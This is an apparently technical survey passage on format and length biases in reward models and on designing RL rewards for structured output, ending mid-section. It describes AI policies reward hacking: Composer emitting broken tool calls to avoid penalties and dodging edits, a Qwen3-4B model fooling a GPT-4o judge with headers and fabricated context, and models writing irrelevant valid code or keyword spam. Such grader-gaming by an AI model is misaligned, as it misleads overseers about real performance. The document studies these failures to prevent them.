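Some corrections change how a reward model scores answers without changing its parameters. SteerRM, the method Sun and colleagues used to block Markdown features, relies on a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's internal state as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Sun and colleagues ran their 500 pairs of Markdown and plain answers through each reward model and looked for features that were consistently much more active on the Markdown version. They set the top ten to zero during scoring and rebuilt the internal state from the rest.

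Across six reward models, accuracy rose by an average of 7.3 points when the wrong answer had the better formatting. It fell by 5.1 points when the right answer had the better formatting, and by 1.0 when both had the same formatting. Even after the rise, accuracy in the first case was only about 53%, so formatting still misled the models often. The method needs a ready-made autoencoder for the model family and at least about 100 pairs. With 50 pairs, it chose mostly different features and gained almost nothing. Sun and colleagues tested it only by scoring pairs.

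Fein and colleagues also correct reward models by changing the models' internals, using few labelled examples. They found that a simple linear change can remove some biases but not others.

In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) tested their correction, CIRM, on policies. CIRM estimates the scores two answers would get if they were alike in length, number of paragraphs, overlap with the prompt, exclamation marks and bold. It uses 500 RewardBench examples to find the neurons whose activity rises or falls most consistently with each property. During scoring, it fixes those neurons at their median values, so they can no longer carry differences between the answers into the scores.

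They compared CIRM with a correction for length alone from Huang, Qiu and Wang (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*. This estimates how much of a score length can explain and subtracts it, which requires only the scores and the answers. It raised accuracy on RewardBench by 3.11 points on average across 33 reward models. Shinoda and colleagues used each version of two reward models to choose the best and worst of five answers per prompt, and trained Gemma-2-9B on the choices with DPO. These are averages per answer on MT-Bench, a set of conversation questions:

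| Reward model and correction | Bold markers | Paragraph breaks | Characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 14.82 | 7.80 | 1,323 |
| GRM, none | 21.22 | 8.62 | 1,538 |
| GRM, CIRM | 20.12 | 7.85 | 1,511 |
| GRM, length calibration | 19.98 | 8.40 | 1,446 |
| FsfairX, none | 18.64 | 7.85 | 1,612 |
| FsfairX, CIRM | 18.38 | 7.90 | 1,611 |
| FsfairX, length calibration | 14.20 | 6.20 | 1,289 |

CIRM prevented about a sixth of the increase in bold with GRM and less with FsfairX. With GRM, it prevented almost all of the increase in paragraph breaks, possibly because the tuning procedure selected 10,000 of GRM's neurons for paragraphs but only 100 for bold. With FsfairX, calibrating for length removed the whole increase in bold, although that method doesn't measure bold. Long answers tend to contain more bold, so a grader that stops favouring length also selects answers with less of it. But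 calibration also left the answers shorter than they were before DPO.

CIRM improved the policies' scores in most of the AlpacaEval comparisons. But the judge was GPT-4 Turbo, which failed the paired-format test, so these gains are weak evidence about format.

### When the format ignores the prompt

*Removing Prompt-template Bias in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports that policies trained for commercial products developed a bias toward one format, whatever format the prompt requested. The paper traces this to the Bradley-Terry formula, which uses only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt. Adding any constant $C(x)$ to every score for prompt $x$ therefore leaves the training loss unchanged.

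The constant would be harmless if it depended only on the prompt. But a reward model scores the prompt and answer together, and if every answer to a request for an academic paper looks like a paper, the constant can come to depend on whether the answer looks like a paper. Suppose papers get a bonus of 3 and short briefs get none. The bonus doesn't change how the reward model ranks answers in the training data, because no pair compares a paper with a brief. During reinforcement learning, however, the policy may answer a request for a brief with a paper. If the paper and a brief each deserve 1 point for content, the paper gets 4 and the brief gets 1.

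The invoice company could have the same problem. If every training answer to an invoice prompt is JSON and every answer to an employee is prose, the data contains no example showing that prose is wrong for the accounting program. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) similarly criticize ordinary reward-model training for widening the gap between the scores of good and bad answers while overlooking the prompt.

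In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, the prompt asked for an advertising phrase about healthy eating. An ordinary reward model scored a technology article higher (−3.01) than an actual advertisement (−3.15). After their correction, the advertisement scored −4.19 and the article −5.76.

The correction adds a head that uses the reward model's state at the last token of the prompt to predict the average score of answers to that prompt. An extra loss pulls the scores of both answers towards this prediction. Before PPO, the developer subtracts the prediction from each score. This subtraction can't change how answers to the same prompt rank, because the prediction depends only on the prompt. It would have no effect in GRPO, which already subtracts the group's mean score. The new ranking in the advertising example must therefore come from the extra loss during reward-model training.

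Wang and colleagues report that the method improved the answers of trained policies. Better answers overall don't show that a policy follows each prompt's format, so a developer should measure that separately. The diagnosis also suggests a more direct repair, adding pairs that compare formats under the same prompt. For the invoice reader, these pairs would mark bare JSON as better than a friendly paragraph when the prompt comes from the accounting program, and the paragraph as better when it comes from an employee.

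### When a correction goes too far

A corrected grader may start to penalise the format it used to favour, or lose some of its ability to judge content. RM-Bench can reveal both. The columns give accuracy when the correct answer has better, equal or worse formatting, and a grader that ignores formatting should do about equally well in all three:

| Reward model | Correction | Better | Equal | Worse |
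|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | None | 88.9 | 74.9 | 47.3 |
| Skywork | SteerRM | 83.9 | 74.1 | 56.5 |
| Skywork | Subtract the average Markdown difference | 20.8 | 54.0 | 81.5 |
| Tülu 3 | None | 91.9 | 73.8 | 33.9 |
| Tülu 3 | SteerRM | 86.4 | 73.6 | 44.2 |
| Tülu 3 | SteerRM with Skywork's features | 54.2 | 63.4 | 62.3 |
| FsfairX | None | 88.4 | 75.7 | 49.8 |
| FsfairX | Length calibration | 59.6 | 74.1 | 80.1 |

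Subtracting the average difference between Markdown and plain answers from Skywork's internal state made it choose the plainer answer about 80% of the time, whether or not that answer was correct. Its accuracy on equally formatted pairs also fell almost to chance. Length calibration reversed FsfairX's preference too, but hardly affected its judgement of equally formatted answers. Tülu 3's accuracy on equally formatted pairs fell by ten points when Sun and colleagues blocked features they had identified in Skywork. Some of these features respond to content as well as format; one is active on headers and code blocks in software documentation.

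Overcorrection does the most harm when the prompt asks for the format. Suppose an employee asks for overdue invoices in a table, and four of eight rollouts use a table and the other four put the same facts in a paragraph. A grader that ignores format gives all eight the same score, so GRPO has nothing to reinforce and the policy doesn't learn to follow the request. A grader that penalises tables trains the policy not to follow the request.

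A win rate of 50% across mixed prompts doesn't rule this out, because opposite preferences on different prompts can cancel out. The RewardBench results for the two-head method don't rule it out either, because Zhang and colleagues had removed the pairs in which only one answer had bold or a list. Developers should therefore test a corrected grader on a separate set of prompts that request a list or table, where the answer in the requested format should win almost every time.

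Li and colleagues' length experiments show that a crude correction can hurt performance. A policy trained with a fixed deduction for every token scored 65.5% on IFEval, the test of checkable instructions, compared with 72.8% for the baseline and 78.0% with DIR. Making DIR's penalty ten times as strong also lowered its accuracy on RM-Bench's easiest pairs from 88.9% to 74.9%.

### Choosing a correction

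A developer who has the preference data and can retrain the reward model has the most options. If the format is rare and no reader needs it, deleting the affected pairs takes little work. For a common format, the two-head method with reordering is a sensible first choice, because it kept accuracy close to or above the original. If a preference remains that a linear correlation would miss, DIR is worth trying. If prompts require different formats, the data must also include pairs that compare those formats under the same prompt.

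A developer who has only the finished grader's weights can use SteerRM if a suitable autoencoder exists. CIRM doesn't need an autoencoder, but it calls for caution because it had only a small effect on bold in trained policies. If length seems to drive the preference, Huang and colleagues' calibration is simpler and works even without the weights. In each case, the best check before full training is a short trial run with the corrected grader. The developer should count how often the format appears in the policy's answers before and after the run, both on prompts that request it and on prompts that don't.

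A developer who can change only an LLM judge's prompt can ask the judge to rate qualities such as truthfulness and instruction-following separately. GPT-4 judged the answers in both UltraFeedback, which used separate ratings, and AlpacaEval, which asked for an overall preference. The preferred answers were 13% longer than the rejected ones in UltraFeedback and 36% longer in AlpacaEval. The two datasets contain different prompts and answers, so the wording of the judge's prompt may not explain the whole difference. Separate ratings also don't always prevent format preferences. ArmoRM, which rates qualities separately, still gave bold text a 98% win rate.

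The judge's prompt should also specify the format the reader needs and instruct the judge to ignore formatting otherwise. If no reader needs Markdown, a program can strip it from every answer before the judge sees it. The judge then can't reward the markup, but it can't detect markup that would break the accounting program either, so another check has to reject those replies. The paired test has to be repeated whenever the prompt's wording changes, including when a new prompt replaces one that a policy has learned to exploit.

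## Deciding how format counts in the reward

A developer who trains a policy for the accounting program has to decide what a reply that loads is worth compared with a reply that has the right total. The reward can ignore the contract, add a bonus for meeting it or subtract a penalty for breaking it. It can also be a gated reward, which pays credit for one property only if another is present. This is what four kinds of reply earn under each rule if the right total is worth 1 point and the bonus or penalty is 0.5:

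| Rule | Right, loads | Right, doesn't load | Wrong, loads | Wrong, doesn't load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore format | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bonus for loading | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Penalty for not loading | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Bonus gated on correctness | 1.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Correctness gated on loading | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The bonus and the penalty are equivalent under GRPO. Every reply scores 0.5 less with the penalty than with the bonus, and GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so the advantages are identical.

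Rewarding correctness only when the output loads suits the accounting program, which can't use a total that doesn't load, even a correct one. The same rule would be too harsh for a chat window, where a correct answer with clumsy formatting keeps most of its value. Giving the format bonus only to correct answers works better there.

### Why a smaller bonus may not help

An obvious way to stop a format bonus from dominating is to make it small. Suppose GRPO samples four replies to a difficult invoice. All four totals are wrong, but one reply loads and earns a bonus of 0.5. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.217, so that reply gets an advantage of 0.375 / 0.217, or about 1.73. The other three get about −0.58 each.

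With a bonus of 0.01, the advantage is again 1.73. As in the earlier example with lists, dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the bonus. For any bonus $b$,

$$A = \frac{b - b/4}{b\sqrt{3}/4} = \sqrt{3} \approx 1.73$$

Using the sample standard deviation gives 1.5 instead, also for every $b$. Many implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, but this makes little difference unless the bonus is about as small. A single correct reply among four would also get 1.73, so training pushes the policy towards a wrong total in valid JSON as hard as it would have pushed it towards the right total.

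The weight does matter once a group contains a correct answer. Suppose one of the three replies that don't load has the right total. With a bonus of 0.5, that reply gets an advantage of 1.51, and the wrong reply that loads gets 0.30. With a bonus of 0.01, the advantages are 1.73 and −0.56. A smaller bonus therefore helps on problems the policy sometimes solves, but not on problems it never solves.

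In practice, too, lowering a reward's weight can have little effect. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained DeepSeek-R1-7B on mathematics with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. Cutting the weight of the length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how many answers ran over the limit. The number clearly rose only when the weight was cut to 0.25.

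Leaving out the division by the standard deviation, as Dr. GRPO does, makes the size of the format bonus matter again. The reply that loads would get 0.375 with the larger bonus and 0.0075 with the smaller one. But when Liu and colleagues tried this with a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a tool-calling task, none of its test outputs had the correct format, compared with 76.3% under standard GRPO. They attribute this to unstable training. The difference in reward scales may also have contributed, because the correctness reward ran from −3 to 3 and the format reward only from 0 to 1.

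Their own method, GDPO, normalises each reward separately and then applies the weights. In the invoice example, a weight of 0.01 would shrink the advantage from 1.73 to 0.017, and a final step would then rescale the whole batch. On the tool-calling task, GDPO raised the share of correctly formatted outputs to 80.7% and average accuracy from 30.2% to 32.8%, over five runs.

### Rewarding one property and losing the other

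A small experiment from 2026 compared three rewards on the same task. The researcher trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct with GRPO on 100 problems from GSM8K, and the prompt asked for the final answer between a pair of tags. The table shows the share of replies that used the tags and the share whose last number was correct, before and after 100 steps:

| Reward | Used the tags | Correct |
|---|---|---|
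| Format only | 43.8% → 100% | 22.8% → 2.5% |
| Correct answer only | 39.0% → 6.2% | 25.8% → 33.5% |
| 0.7 × correct + 0.3 × format | 39.0% → 83.8% | 25.8% → 32.5% |

After 20 steps with the format-only reward, the model used the tags in 97% of its replies, but its accuracy had dropped to 6%. The accuracy reward accepted the right number anywhere in the reply, so using the tags didn't increase the reward, and the model almost stopped using them.

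Both properties improved, although the researcher had expected the easier reward in the mixture to crowd out the harder one. This is consistent with the four-answer calculation. The model could already solve about a quarter of the problems, so many groups of eight rollouts probably contained a correct answer, and in those groups the larger weight on correctness had an effect. On problems the model could rarely solve, the same mixture might have taught it only to use the tags.

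The researcher trained a very small model once with each reward and tested it on 50 problems. The one-point difference in final accuracy between the last two runs therefore isn't evidence that either reward is better. The collapse from 22.8% to 2.5% is too large to be a measurement error, though another run might not repeat it exactly.

### From a sum to a gate

In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a book about training models on one or a few graphics processors, Luv Verma (2026) writes that adding format credit to the reward is misleading when correct answers are out of the model's reach. The format score climbs to 1 and the total reward looks like progress, but accuracy stays near zero. Developers often report this pattern online and ask whether it is a bug, according to Verma, who recommends multiplying the format credit by correctness instead of adding it,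 so that a well-formatted wrong answer earns no more than a badly formatted one.

Verma later ran into a more complex version of the problem with a 4-billion-parameter agent that answers questions by searching. The main part of its reward was F1, which measures how much the words of an answer overlap with those of the reference. Verma added credit for answers supported by the retrieved text and subtracted penalties for too many tool calls, repeated searches and malformed tool calls. These extra terms counted whether or not the answer was right.

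Between steps 500 and 1,000, the training reward rose to about 0.50, while the share of exactly correct answers on separate test questions fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. Around step 1,300, the outputs grew long enough to hit the length limit, and the run collapsed. Verma doubled the limit, but the run collapsed again at step 1,416, so the limit was not the cause.

The replacement was a gated reward. If $F$ is the F1 score and $B$ is the sum of the other four terms, the new reward is

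$$r = F + \frac{F}{1 + e^{-F}}\,B$$

The fraction is the gate. It is 0 when the answer has no overlap with the reference, 0.31 when $F$ is 0.5 and 0.73 when $F$ is 1. Behaviour such as searching sparingly therefore earns nothing unless the answer is at least partly right.

Verma reports that the hacking stopped. In a comparison run without the gate, training didn't collapse but gave worse results. With F1 as the only reward term, the agent made far too many tool calls, and training collapsed by about step 600. None of the completed tests removed only the penalty for malformed calls, so the evidence supports gating the whole bundle of terms but doesn't show what the format term contributed.

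Verma prefers a smooth gate to an all-or-nothing one partly because it keeps the reward differentiable. That reason is weak, since GRPO never differentiates the reward. In practice, a smooth gate helps by letting two partly right answers get different scores, but multiplying $B$ by $F$ itself would do that too.

This gate also has two drawbacks for an output contract. It removes the penalty for a malformed tool call whenever the answer is completely wrong, so on hard questions the reward doesn't discourage invalid calls. Large penalties can also make a right answer score below a wrong one. If $B$ is −1.5, a perfect answer gets 1 − 1.10 = −0.10 and a completely wrong one gets 0.

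Gating can loosen the contract in other ways. When Liu and colleagues paid the length reward only for correct answers, DeepSeek-R1-7B solved more of the hard AIME competition problems but exceeded the limit far more often:

| Training | Length reward | Correct | Over 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | For any answer | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GRPO | For correct answers only | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO | For any answer | 53.1% | 0.2% |
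| GDPO | For correct answers only | 57.7% | 12.3% |

This is a good trade if 4,000 tokens is only a preference, but it could be a very bad one if a program rejects anything longer. With GRPO and the gated reward, the share of answers that are both correct and short enough could be as low as 24.1%, compared with at least 48.1% without the gate. For a hard limit, the developer should reverse the gate, rewarding a correct answer only if it fits.

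### When every answer is wrong

With either gated rule, all four wrong invoice replies score 0, so the policy learns nothing from the group. That is better than learning to put wrong totals in valid JSON. But if every reply scores 0 in nearly every group, training can't start. Developers call this a cold start.

Verma trained a 32-billion-parameter model on hard competition mathematics, with a reward of 1 or 0 and eight attempts per problem. In about 70% of the steps, every attempt failed and the model did not change. Verma was about to stop the run before noticing that the mean reward in the remaining steps was a healthy 0.48.

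One remedy is to fine-tune the model on worked examples before any reward training. In one of Verma's projects, a few hundred solutions and 313 steps were enough. The examples show the model the required format, so more of its rollouts are readable and the format bonus may no longer be necessary. The developer should check answers that the model writes on its own, because a model can learn to predict each next token of a correct example well and still produce malformed answers.

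Starting with easier problems also helps. If the policy solves a problem 2% of the time, only about 15% of groups of eight attempts will contain a correct answer. If it solves the problem 20% of the time, about 83% will. The developer can add harder problems as the policy improves.

Partial credit for content gives wrong answers different scores, so the model can learn from a group of answers even when none is fully right. But the credit has to measure real progress. For the invoice reader, credit for the currency alone would be a poor choice if most invoices are in euros, because the model could earn it by always answering "EUR". Credit for each correct line item would be harder to earn without reading the invoice.

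A method called DAPO discards groups in which every rollout has the same reward and samples new prompts to replace them. This avoids wasted updates but requires extra rollouts, and it can't help if the policy never succeeds. A format bonus can also interfere with the filter. In the four-answer example, the bonus makes the rewards differ, so a filter based on total reward would keep the group, and the policy would train on a difference in format alone. The filter should therefore be based only on correctness.

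### Outputs that the grader cannot read

Some rollouts are too malformed for the grader to assess their content. If developers leave these out of training, the policy can avoid bad scores by producing malformed output. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a case at Cursor, a company that makes a code editor and trains its coding model, Composer, on users' reactions. The developers originally discarded examples with an invalid tool call. Composer began to produce broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the negative reward. The developers fixed this by keeping the broken calls in the data as negative examples.

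Suppose success earns 1, failure earns −1, and a broken call is discarded, which counts as 0. On a task with a 20% chance of success, a valid attempt earns 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average, so a broken call scores better. The same is true of any task with less than a 50% chance of success. If a broken call also earns −1, a valid attempt scores better on average whenever it has any chance of success. In general, unreadable outputs should stay in the batch and never score above the worst readable answer.

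The rule applies to the invoice reader too, even though a wrong total that loads does more damage than a reply that causes an error message. If the developer scored the wrong total lower, the policy would have an incentive like Composer's to break its JSON on difficult invoices. It is safer to give the policy a valid way to decline, such as an empty total that sends the invoice to an employee. If declining earns 0 while wrong totals and unreadable replies both earn −1, the policy scores best by declining when its chance of being right is below 50%, and it never gains by breaking the contract.

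The developer then has to watch how often the policy declines. Jackson and colleagues describe a second case in which part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made. Composer started asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. The share of replies with edits fell sharply until the developers noticed and changed the reward. Jackson and colleagues give no figures for either case, but the faults arose in a real product and the explanation is straightforward.

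The training setup can also make outputs unreadable. Verma's first run on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, cut off every rollout at 256 tokens, so no answer was complete. Raising the limit to 1,024 tokens solved the problem. Only about 3% of rollouts were then cut off, and the reward reached 2.96 out of about 3. Penalising the unfinished answers would have taught the first policy nothing, since they all failed in the same way. Discarding them would be risky too, because a policy could learn to write until the limit whenever it was likely to fail. Discarding a rollout after something like a server crash is safe as long as the policy can't cause the crash.

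The grader also shouldn't guess the answer when the agreed marker is missing. Verma recommends scoring such a reply as unreadable instead of searching the text for another number, because a policy can learn to exploit the search. This makes it more important that the extractor recognises every form the contract allows.

### Training for structure on purpose

When a model rarely produces the required format, a developer may want format to be the main thing it learns. Yao, Huang and colleagues tested a simple reward for this in *ReFF*. A program checks the format of each answer and gives 1 if the format is correct and −1 if it is not. The reward ignores content, but a KL penalty keeps the policy close to the original model.

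One of their tasks was to split captions into lines of at most 42 characters and blocks of at most two lines. The table gives results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. F1 here measures the quality of the split:

| Training | Met the format | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.6% | 47.3 |
| Format reward, on the test prompts without their answers | 95.0% | 46.4 |
| Format reward, on separate training prompts | 99.8% | 40.9 |
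| Worked examples | 38.2% | 63.6 |
| Worked examples, then format reward | 75.5% | 61.6 |

The format-only reward did far less damage here than in the GSM8K experiment. The penalty may be one reason. The task may be another, because most of a caption's content is already in the prompt, so the policy has less to get wrong than when it solves a mathematics problem. Teaching the content with examples first and then rewarding the format gave the best balance between the two, although its outputs matched the format less often than those trained with the reward alone.

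The same reward failed on XDL, a language for describing chemistry experiments, where the checker only tested whether the code compiled. Training on this task raised the share of outputs that passed from 13.3% to 52.6%. But in the example Yao and colleagues print, the model wrote a short, valid program that had nothing to do with the instruction. They didn't measure the quality of the XDL answers, because that takes expert knowledge, so it is unclear how much of the improvement was real.

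In *RL-Struct*, Hu and Wu (2025) rewarded content as well as format. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to write recipes as JSON. The reward was a weighted sum of five terms: valid JSON (1), the required field names (1), overlap with the reference answer (0.5), use of a Markdown code block (0.5), and length (0.1). The trained model produced valid JSON 92.1% of the time and had a content score of 84.5%, compared with 72.1% and 80.0% for fine-tuning on examples alone.

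In their tests, removing individual reward terms showed that each one taught roughly what it measured. Without the reward for valid JSON, validity fell to 68.3%. Without the reward for field names, 90.5% of outputs were still valid, but structural accuracy fell from 89.7% to 45.6% because required fields were missing. Constrained decoding reached 100% validity with no reward training, but it took about six times as long to generate text in their set-up and left the content score at 79.5%.

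The reward gives points for a code fence, but the accounting program can't load JSON inside one. An output can earn points for both the fence and valid JSON only if the training code removes the fence before parsing. A policy trained this way could score very well on validity and still fail every time in the accounting system. The reward check should therefore run the same parser on the same unedited text as the program that will read the output.

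In Hu and Wu's runs, the model learned valid syntax in the first 100 steps, then improved its content more gradually. They suggest that structure is easier to learn and that its larger reward weights favoured it. The order differed in *SAW* (2026), which used a tool-calling task. There, the correctness reward levelled off early while the format reward kept changing. The difference may come from how well the models followed the format before training. In Liu and colleagues' version of that task, the smaller model initially used the correct format in only 4.7% of its test outputs, so training had few well-formed examples to reinforce.

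Developers sometimes discover a requirement only after training has broken it. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero to reason using rewards alone, and *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports that the model's text was hard to read and switched between languages. For the next model, R1, DeepSeek began training with worked examples and added a reward for language consistency. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) describes this reward as the share of words in the model's reasoning that are in the target language.

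*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports a test of the language reward on a 7-billion-parameter model. Without the reward, the model increasingly mixed languages during training. With it, language consistency stayed stable, mathematics scores were about the same and coding scores were slightly lower. DeepSeek accepted the small loss because people found the output easier to read. There would have been little reason to accept it if a program had been the only reader of the final answer.

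### When the instruction crowds out the task

Checkable instructions, such as "mention this word five times", look like ideal material for training because a program can grade them exactly. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, the paper that introduced IFBench, found a serious side effect. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model on prompts with several such instructions and rewarded it only for obeying them:

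| Reward | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Instructions only | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Instructions and a reward model | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

After training, the model followed far more instructions, including types it had not been trained on, but did worse on AlpacaEval's general requests. One prompt contained a question about what discount would maximise a flower shop's profit, with instructions to include certain keywords and highlighted sections in the answer. The model repeated the keywords in bold over and over and never addressed the shop.

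Pyatkin and colleagues then added a reward model as a second grader, which scored a response only if it obeyed at least one instruction. A score above 7, roughly the average, added 1 point, and a lower score subtracted 0.5. This removed most of the loss on AlpacaEval, but also most of the gain on IFBench. They used the Tülu 3 reward model, which often chose well-formatted wrong answers in Sun and colleagues' tests, so the change may also introduce a new format preference.

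Newer models show the same conflict. Yoon and colleagues asked DeepSeek V4 Pro to answer a request and include exactly five numbers. It replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4", which earns full marks for following the instruction. Three LLM judges gave this reply 2.00 out of 10 for quality, compared with 9.33 for the model's answer without the number requirement.

They also trained five model set-ups with between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters. Rewarding only obedience raised the average IFBench score from 26.98 to 44.93 but lowered answer quality from 4.51 to 2.96 out of 10. Quality dropped by 2.05 points on prompts where the model went from failing the instructions to obeying them, so part of the apparent gain in obedience came from answers that neglected the request.

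Their remedy, CALIF, estimates quality without a second grader. Before training, the starting model answers each prompt twice, once with the added instructions and once without. The method then calculates how probable each answer is, per token, according to the starting model when it sees only the request. This gives a lower bound $\ell_0$ from the answer with instructions and an upper bound $\ell_1$ from the other. If a rollout has probability score $\ell$ and obeys a share $v$ of the instructions, its reward is

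$$r = \begin{cases} v & \text{if } \ell < \ell_0 \\ v + 0.1 & \text{if } \ell_0 \le \ell \le \ell_1 \text{ and } v > 0 \\ 0 & \text{if } \ell > \ell_1 \end{cases}$$

A rollout between the bounds that follows no instructions also gets 0. A string of keywords is an improbable answer to a question about flower prices, so it falls below $\ell_0$ and misses the bonus. The upper bound is necessary because repetitive text is highly probable. When Yoon and colleagues simply rewarded probability, the average length of a 1.7-billion-parameter model's answers grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens. The answers were full of repeated phrases, and their quality score fell from 3.98 to 1.91.

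With CALIF, the average IFBench score across the five set-ups rose to 34.64, and quality stayed at 4.59. The smaller rise in obedience is the trade-off for keeping the answers useful. In tests on the 1.7-billion-parameter model, bonuses from 0.001 to 1 all raised obedience without lowering quality. The four-answer calculation helps explain why such a tiny bonus works. When every rollout in a group obeys the same share of the instructions and stays below the upper bound, the rewards differ only by the bonus, and GRPO scales that difference up to full strength.

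A stronger KL penalty couldn't replace CALIF. When Yoon and colleagues made the penalty strong enough to restore the small model's original quality, the model's IFBench score rose only from 22.22 to 23.00, compared with 28.78 under CALIF.

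## Telling better formatting from better answers

A rising score on questions that a model never trained on is usually good evidence of improvement, but it is much weaker evidence when the grader also supplied the training reward. A policy that has learned to exploit a grader will score well on any question that grader marks.

In *When the Judge Gets Played*, Su (2026) found such a case by accident while training models to answer questions, solve mathematics problems and decline questions that have no answer. Su trained each of four starting models on each of four reward mixtures, for a total of 16 GRPO runs. Three of the mixtures included HotpotQA, a set of questions that need facts from several sources. GPT-4o judged the HotpotQA answers against reference answers, using a long prompt that OpenAI had written for SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. Su also tested the models on SimpleQA,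 which none of them had trained on, again with GPT-4o as the judge.

Qwen3-4B, trained only on HotpotQA, scored about 5% on SimpleQA for roughly the first 400 steps. Over the next few hundred steps, its SimpleQA score jumped to about 95%, and its HotpotQA score rose from about 30% to about 95%. Nothing similar happened in the other 15 runs. Su suspected an exploit because the gain was so large and sudden. The SimpleQA score was also doubtful because training on other questions could hardly have taught a small model nearly all the specific facts the test asks for.

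### How Su traced the gain to the judge

The first check needed no judge. A program looked in each answer for the reference answer or its significant words. These are the results on a fixed sample of 150 SimpleQA questions at the end of training:

| Model | Contained the reference | GPT-4o judged correct | Judged correct without the reference, as a share of all judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, HotpotQA only | 6.7% | 31.3% | 85% |
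| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 8.0% | 5.3% | 12% |
| Qwen3-4B, mixed rewards | 10.0% | 4.7% | 29% |
| Qwen3-8B, HotpotQA only | 4.0% | 4.0% | 33% |

GPT-4o accepted 47 of the suspect model's 150 answers, and about 40 of those did not contain the reference answer. Only 10 of the 150 answers (6.7%) contained it, two fewer than before training. Su's summary gives the 6.7% as a share of the accepted answers, but the table shows it is a share of all answers. On HotpotQA, GPT-4o accepted 50.7% of the answers, and 16.0% contained the reference answer.

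The 31.3% figure is far below the 95% in the training curves. Su explains only that the lower figure comes from the fixed sample at the end of training. The evaluations during training also used 150 questions, so chance differences in the questions drawn can't explain a gap of more than 60 points. The saved model, the generation settings or something else presumably differed as well. The safe comparison is 31.3% with 6.7%, because both figures describe the same answers.

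Su then had GPT-4o grade the same answers five more times. It accepted between 32.0% and 34.0% of the SimpleQA answers each time, and at least 95% of answers got the same grade in all five rounds. Random variation in the grading therefore wasn't the cause. Repeating the grading can't detect a bias, though, because a biased judge can make the same mistake every time.

Simple counts showed how the answers had changed. On HotpotQA, 59% of the suspect model's answers had Markdown headers, compared with at most 22% in any other run. A section labelled "Key context" appeared in 55%, compared with at most 13% in other runs. Su attributes the inflated scores to format, but also describes these context sections as fabricated. Invented background is content, and it may have helped convince the judge.

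To test the effect of format more directly, Su had GPT-4o rewrite answers with headers and bullet points while keeping the answer itself unchanged, and then judged them again. Su repeated this with a second rewriter, labelled "GPT-5 (o3)". The table gives the percentage of answers that GPT-4o judged correct:

| Version of Qwen3-4B | Test | Original | GPT-4o's rewrite | Second rewriter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
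| Untrained | SimpleQA | 5.3 | 17.3 | 20.0 |
| Untrained | HotpotQA | 24.0 | 31.3 | 36.0 |
| Mixed rewards | SimpleQA | 4.7 | 16.7 | 22.0 |
| Mixed rewards | HotpotQA | 24.0 | 36.7 | 39.3 |
| Mathematics only | SimpleQA | 3.3 | 14.7 | – |
| HotpotQA only | SimpleQA | 31.3 | 41.3 | 30.0 |
| HotpotQA only | HotpotQA | 50.7 | 46.7 | 45.3 |

Rewriting raised the scores of the other versions by 7 to 17 points. It lowered the suspect model's score in three of four tests and raised it by 10 points in the fourth. Su concludes that training had already brought the policy's style close to the one the judge scores highest, so most changes could only lower its score. The 10-point rise doesn't fit this explanation, and the three falls amount to only two, six and eight answers out of 150. The gains for the other versions are better evidence, because they show that reformatting ordinary answers changed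 GPT-4o's verdicts.

But a rewriter may also change the content, such as by correcting an answer it recognises as wrong. Only 12 of the untrained model's SimpleQA answers contained the reference answer, yet GPT-4o accepted 30 after the second rewriter had edited them. Either GPT-4o accepted many wrong answers or the rewriter supplied some right ones. Searching the rewritten answers for the reference answer would have helped show which happened, but Su doesn't report doing so.

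The matching rule is also crude. It rejects correct answers worded differently from the reference and accepts wrong answers that happen to mention it. But it applied equally to every model, and its scores for the other three in the first table roughly matched the judge's, so crude matching is unlikely to explain a gap of nearly 25 points in one run. The main weakness of the evidence is that the exploit appeared only once, so the case shows that it can happen but gives little idea of how often.

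Su replaced the training judge with one that checks only whether the model's answer means the same as the reference. Its five-line prompt contains the question and both answers. Su has since trained many more models without seeing the exploit again, which is encouraging but weak evidence that the new prompt is safer. Only 12 of the original runs trained with the old judge, and one of them exploited it. If the rate had stayed at one in twelve, there would still have been a 42% chance of seeing no exploit in ten further runs. Su also now uses the new judge for both training and evaluation, so a policy that slowly learned to exploit it would again score well on both.

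### The extractor can create a gain

Grading with a program avoids a judge's preference for headers, but the result then depends on how the program finds the answer. The small GSM8K experiment in which a format-only reward destroyed the model's accuracy also compared three extractors on the same 500 solutions. The lenient extractor accepted a solution if the right number appeared anywhere in it, another took the last number, and the strict one read only the text between the answer tags. Claude Haiku 4.5 identified the answer each solution actually gave, after agreeing with the researcher on 48 of 50 trial cases. The researcher traced both disagreements to mistakes in the human labels.

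Precision is the share of accepted solutions that were really correct, and recall is the share of correct solutions that the extractor accepted. F1 combines them as $2PR/(P+R)$, where $P$ is precision and $R$ is recall. The last column follows from the study's counts:

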